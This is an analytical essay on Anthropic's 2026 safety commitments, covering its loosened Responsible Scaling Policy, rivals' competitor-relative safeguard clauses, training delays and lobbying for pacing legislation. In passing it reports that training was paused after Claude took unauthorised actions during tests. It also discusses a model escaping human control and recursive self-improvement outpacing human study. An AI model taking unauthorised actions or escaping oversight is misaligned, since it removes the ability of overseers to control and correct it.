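An entrant can acknowledge both effects, as Amodei did in November 2026, and then carry on as before, so its later conduct is better evidence of whether it accepts responsibility for them. Four duties follow from the argument. An entrant that can foresee its rivals hurrying should weigh that before releasing a model. If it claims credit for their safety, it should also look for evidence that they are rushing. If it could do as much good from slightly behind, it should give up some of its lead. And because no company can slow its rivals by itself, it should support rules that bind them all.

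| Duty | Signs that the entrant does it | Signs that it only talks about it |
|---|---|---|
| Count rivals' likely reaction before a release | A dated forecast of which rivals will hurry and by how much, and some releases that changed because of it | General remarks about the danger of racing, or forecasts that always favour release |
| Publish evidence on both effects | Cases of rivals hurrying beside cases of rivals copying safety practices, with the same tests for each | A list of good influences alone |
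| Give up some lead where following would serve as well | A delay that costs the company something and whose dates an outsider has confirmed | A delay that only the company can date, or that leaves its position unchanged |
| Support rules that bind everyone | Published bill text, and lobbying for it even where it hurts the entrant | Strict proposals in public and weaker drafts in private |

The entrant need not publish the forecast before the release, since doing so would reveal its plans to rivals. Embedded evaluators could read it at the time, and the entrant could publish it a year later alongside what happened. Writing the forecast also requires no agreement with rivals, which competition law might forbid.

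### Counting how rivals will react

Anthropic's clearest test in 2026 came on 24 February, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready. An escape clause had always made that pledge conditional. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own promises are fairly modest, such as keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding measures, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, are now recommendations. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high standard and reserve the right to lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower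 standard and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that the company promises to delay dangerous AI only while it thinks it is well ahead of its rivals.

If publishing the RSP in 2023 led other developers to adopt safety frameworks, loosening it may lead them to weaken those frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing, without offering the extra transparency that Anthropic offered in return. So far this is only a forecast. A critic who blames Anthropic for a rival's weaker framework would need the same kinds of evidence as someone who credits it with the original frameworks. The critic would have to show that the rival loosened its rules after February and would probably have kept its commitment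 if Anthropic hadn't changed its own policy. Ideally, people inside the rival would also name Anthropic's change as a reason. No public case seems to meet that standard yet.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, takes significant responsibility for the change and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He also considered how rivals would react. His main argument is that a pause by Anthropic alone would not slow anyone else, and he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity. He also thought that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and probably help its rivals recruit and raise money.

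Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop for a long time, so they were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. As for setting a bad example, he believes that no frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this, so little is lost if others admit that too. He would rather see companies compete on the quality of their risk reports, which outsiders can compare, than on the wording of their promises.

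Karnofsky's account is probably the most detailed anyone at Anthropic has given of how rivals would respond to one of its decisions, so it counts towards the duty to consider their reactions. But it is hard to combine with Amodei's concession that Anthropic accelerates rivals by being ahead, because Karnofsky expects them to press harder if Anthropic stops. Both could be right, since a company may speed up to catch a leader and speed up again when the leader stops. Anthropic needs to know which effect is larger to choose sensibly between leading, following and pausing, but both men write about the direction of these effects rather than their size.

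Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to like it more. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't honour. They also like Anthropic's new promise to try to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and no more expensive, which lets rivals raise Anthropic's standards. But they still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that people would react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable and deploys the model anyway.

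### When every company can point to another

Several other developers, like Anthropic, have rules that depend on what others do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly weighed the risk from their own models against that from competitors' models.

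| Company | Date | How other developers' models come into it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of some measures could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It later removed this line but kept a similar idea for security |
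| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing research and tools, which might include other models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer lacks comparable ones, provided that it stays more protective than that developer and says so publicly |

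The six clauses differ a lot in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote explicitly about lowering safeguards, whereas Amazon's framework may not refer to competitors' models at all.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, since a second company may achieve little by refusing to help a terrorist who can already get the same help from another company's model. But Williams and colleagues point out that the second company would have to establish that the other model is equally capable, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies struggle to make the first two judgements even about their own models. The third condition often fails because risks add up. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second model like it could roughly double the chance that at least one escapes.

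OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the developer it cites is useful, but it doesn't stop standards from falling. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, and the two careful ones both have OpenAI's clause. Both can cite the third and drop to 4. Each could truthfully say it was still safer than the company it was responding to, although it had given up at least half of its protection. OpenAI's requirement that total risk must not meaningfully rise is supposed to prevent this, but the company would be judging its own effect on risk while under commercial pressure.

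If several companies lower their safeguards in this way, each can blame the others. Williams and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a worker spends time in five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An entrant that wants credit for raising the industry's standards should be at least as reluctant to use this excuse as those courts are to accept it. It could promise never to cite a rival's weak safeguards as a reason for weakening its own, or at least promise to let an outside evaluator check the comparison first.

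### Publishing evidence on both effects

Anthropic now publishes more about its own risks than it did under the earlier policy. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, the report must also compare the system's capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says it will openly grade its own progress towards them. The weakness is that it could set easy goals or grade itself leniently.

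The best sign of openness came in the autumn, when Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to the Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the review estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, and METR thought AI had caused much of the increase. A company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to invite a review that could lead to that finding.

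METR measured Anthropic's pace, but the charge of acceleration is about its rivals' pace. In October, Amodei listed nine costly decisions that he said had made AI safer, but he doesn't seem to have published a similar list of times when Anthropic made a rival hurry. He already uses new recruits to send messages to rivals, so he could start such a list by asking recruits who have worked for rivals whether those companies ever moved up a launch or shortened a test because of Anthropic.

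Confidentiality agreements would limit what former employees could say, and those who have just left may be too ready to call the company reckless. An outside evaluator would be more believable. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could ask staff at each why a date had moved. However, its present task at OpenAI is much narrower, and both companies would have to let it publish what it learned.

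### Giving up some of the lead

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. It also warned that a pause by one company would have limited impact and would mainly change who was leading, as Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported. This is a fair argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against moving from first place to a close second, because following means letting another company lead, and Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. To argue against following, Anthropic would have to add that the new leader would be much more careless, or that its own influence on safety would fade quickly.

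That same month Anthropic released a model it had held back since February. The Next Web treats this as part of a paradox, in which the company weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. The release is consistent with the delay if the safeguards were ready by then. It is harder to reconcile with wanting to slow the field, since a public release is among the things most likely to make rivals hurry.

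By September both leading companies were releasing some models more slowly and pausing some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before going back. Exit criteria are good because an evaluator can check whether a team met them.

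Amodei announced a larger set of steps in his November essay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Amodei said the company would extend the six-week training delay if it was not satisfied by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while it continued testing.

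Anthropic also began an experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. The wait is meant to keep *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, from outpacing the people who study those systems. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The wait bears directly on the speed effect because a company that withholds a model from customers while using it to build the next one may give up revenue without slowing down.

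These steps go further than Kaplan's remark in February would suggest, because Anthropic took them without waiting for its rivals to do the same. They are also easier to reverse than a standing pledge.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed criticism. It questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the training delay happened, since nobody outside saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The post concedes one piece of evidence, which is that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. METR's embedded team could settle much of the remaining doubt by confirming the dates and checking a sample of the exempt research.

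What Anthropic loses by the delay is harder to establish. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay harmless. Tech Trenches notes that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, and investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. A better measure would be whether Anthropic loses customers or its place at the front of the field in 2027. It was still releasing new products that autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

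Even a delay with confirmed dates and a clear sacrifice might not show that Anthropic accepts responsibility for its rivals' speed. Its stated reasons were better security and better alignment of its own next model, which are good reasons, but a developer without rivals would have them too. To meet the duty to give up some lead, Anthropic would have to ask whether it needs to be first and say what it would expect to lose by coming second.

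The developer could also say when it would stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would realise this in time. Karnofsky said in February that he had a private document about when a lone pause would be right, and that he might turn it into something public. Publishing it would have little downside for Anthropic. Outsiders could then compare events with the conditions it sets out, even if the company never promised to act on them automatically.

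Rivals have given Anthropic little encouragement to go further. OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators but not the training delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. This fits Karnofsky's view that one company's restraint does not spread easily, but doesn't prove it.

### Supporting rules that bind everyone

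A law requiring rivals to slow down as well would solve the problem Karnofsky describes, because they could no longer treat Anthropic's restraint as an opportunity. Williams and Freund drew the same conclusion in the spring. They argued that if Anthropic really thinks the main obstacle is collective action, then by its own logic it must push harder for regulation than it was doing.

Amodei moved in that direction in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses *pacing* to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so, without a halt to training or technical progress. His plan had three steps: embed evaluators at every frontier company, establish common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.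 Anthropic took the first step, the only one it could take by itself. Amodei noted that some of the most useful coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

The November sequel turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. Regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Amodei also wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. A company can reasonably do less alone than it would accept under a law that also covered its competitors, but Anthropic should explain why it chose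 14 days rather than 30.

Putting a proposal into a bill is harder than making it in an essay. That autumn the press obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. The main complaint was about *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states would keep an important role. He also said the draft left out some newer ideas, including those on pacing, because the company was still working out how to put them into law.

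In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) rejected this defence. He did not think the draft contained a very strong federal standard, and he considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic was willing to circulate it as late as September. Companies often ask legislators for less than they want, so a modest draft doesn't prove that the public proposals were insincere. But a first draft tends to shape the negotiation that follows, and starting too low would harm everyone the law was supposed to protect.

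In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should primarily be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's next draft contains the same principle.

In a report published the day before Anthropic's June statement, OpenAI also argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Since both companies say this, they have less excuse for failing to support the same bill. If each backs only the version that suits its own products, Congress may pass neither.

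Two critics of the pacing proposals doubt that the companies should have so much influence over the answer. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in 2023, replied to talk of an industry "dynamic" that the companies made the race themselves. He is largely right, since the dynamic consists of their decisions. That doesn't show that they all contributed equally, and the evidence for Anthropic's part is strongest for the launch of ChatGPT and weaker after that. But to the extent that Anthropic helped create the race, it owes it to others to help slow it, and it deserves less praise for supporting a law to do so than a bystander would.

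Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objected that the companies should not set the pace. Amodei's legislative proposals partly meet this objection because they would give the decision to Congress and regulators. Until a law passes, however, Anthropic decides how long its delays last and when its safeguards are good enough, and its chief executive suggested the waiting period now under discussion. Freedom Bunker reports a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He thinks that if only companies with armies of lawyers can follow the rules, the incumbents would get to write them and shut everyone else out.

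Anthropic knows things about frontier models that legislators need to know, so it can't answer these objections by keeping quiet about legislation. It could answer them by publishing every draft it sends to Congress and by supporting rules stricter than the ones it proposed. If Congress considered a wait of 180 days instead of 60 to 90, and outside experts thought the longer period was justified, Anthropic's lobbyists would have to decide whether to help the bill or weaken it.
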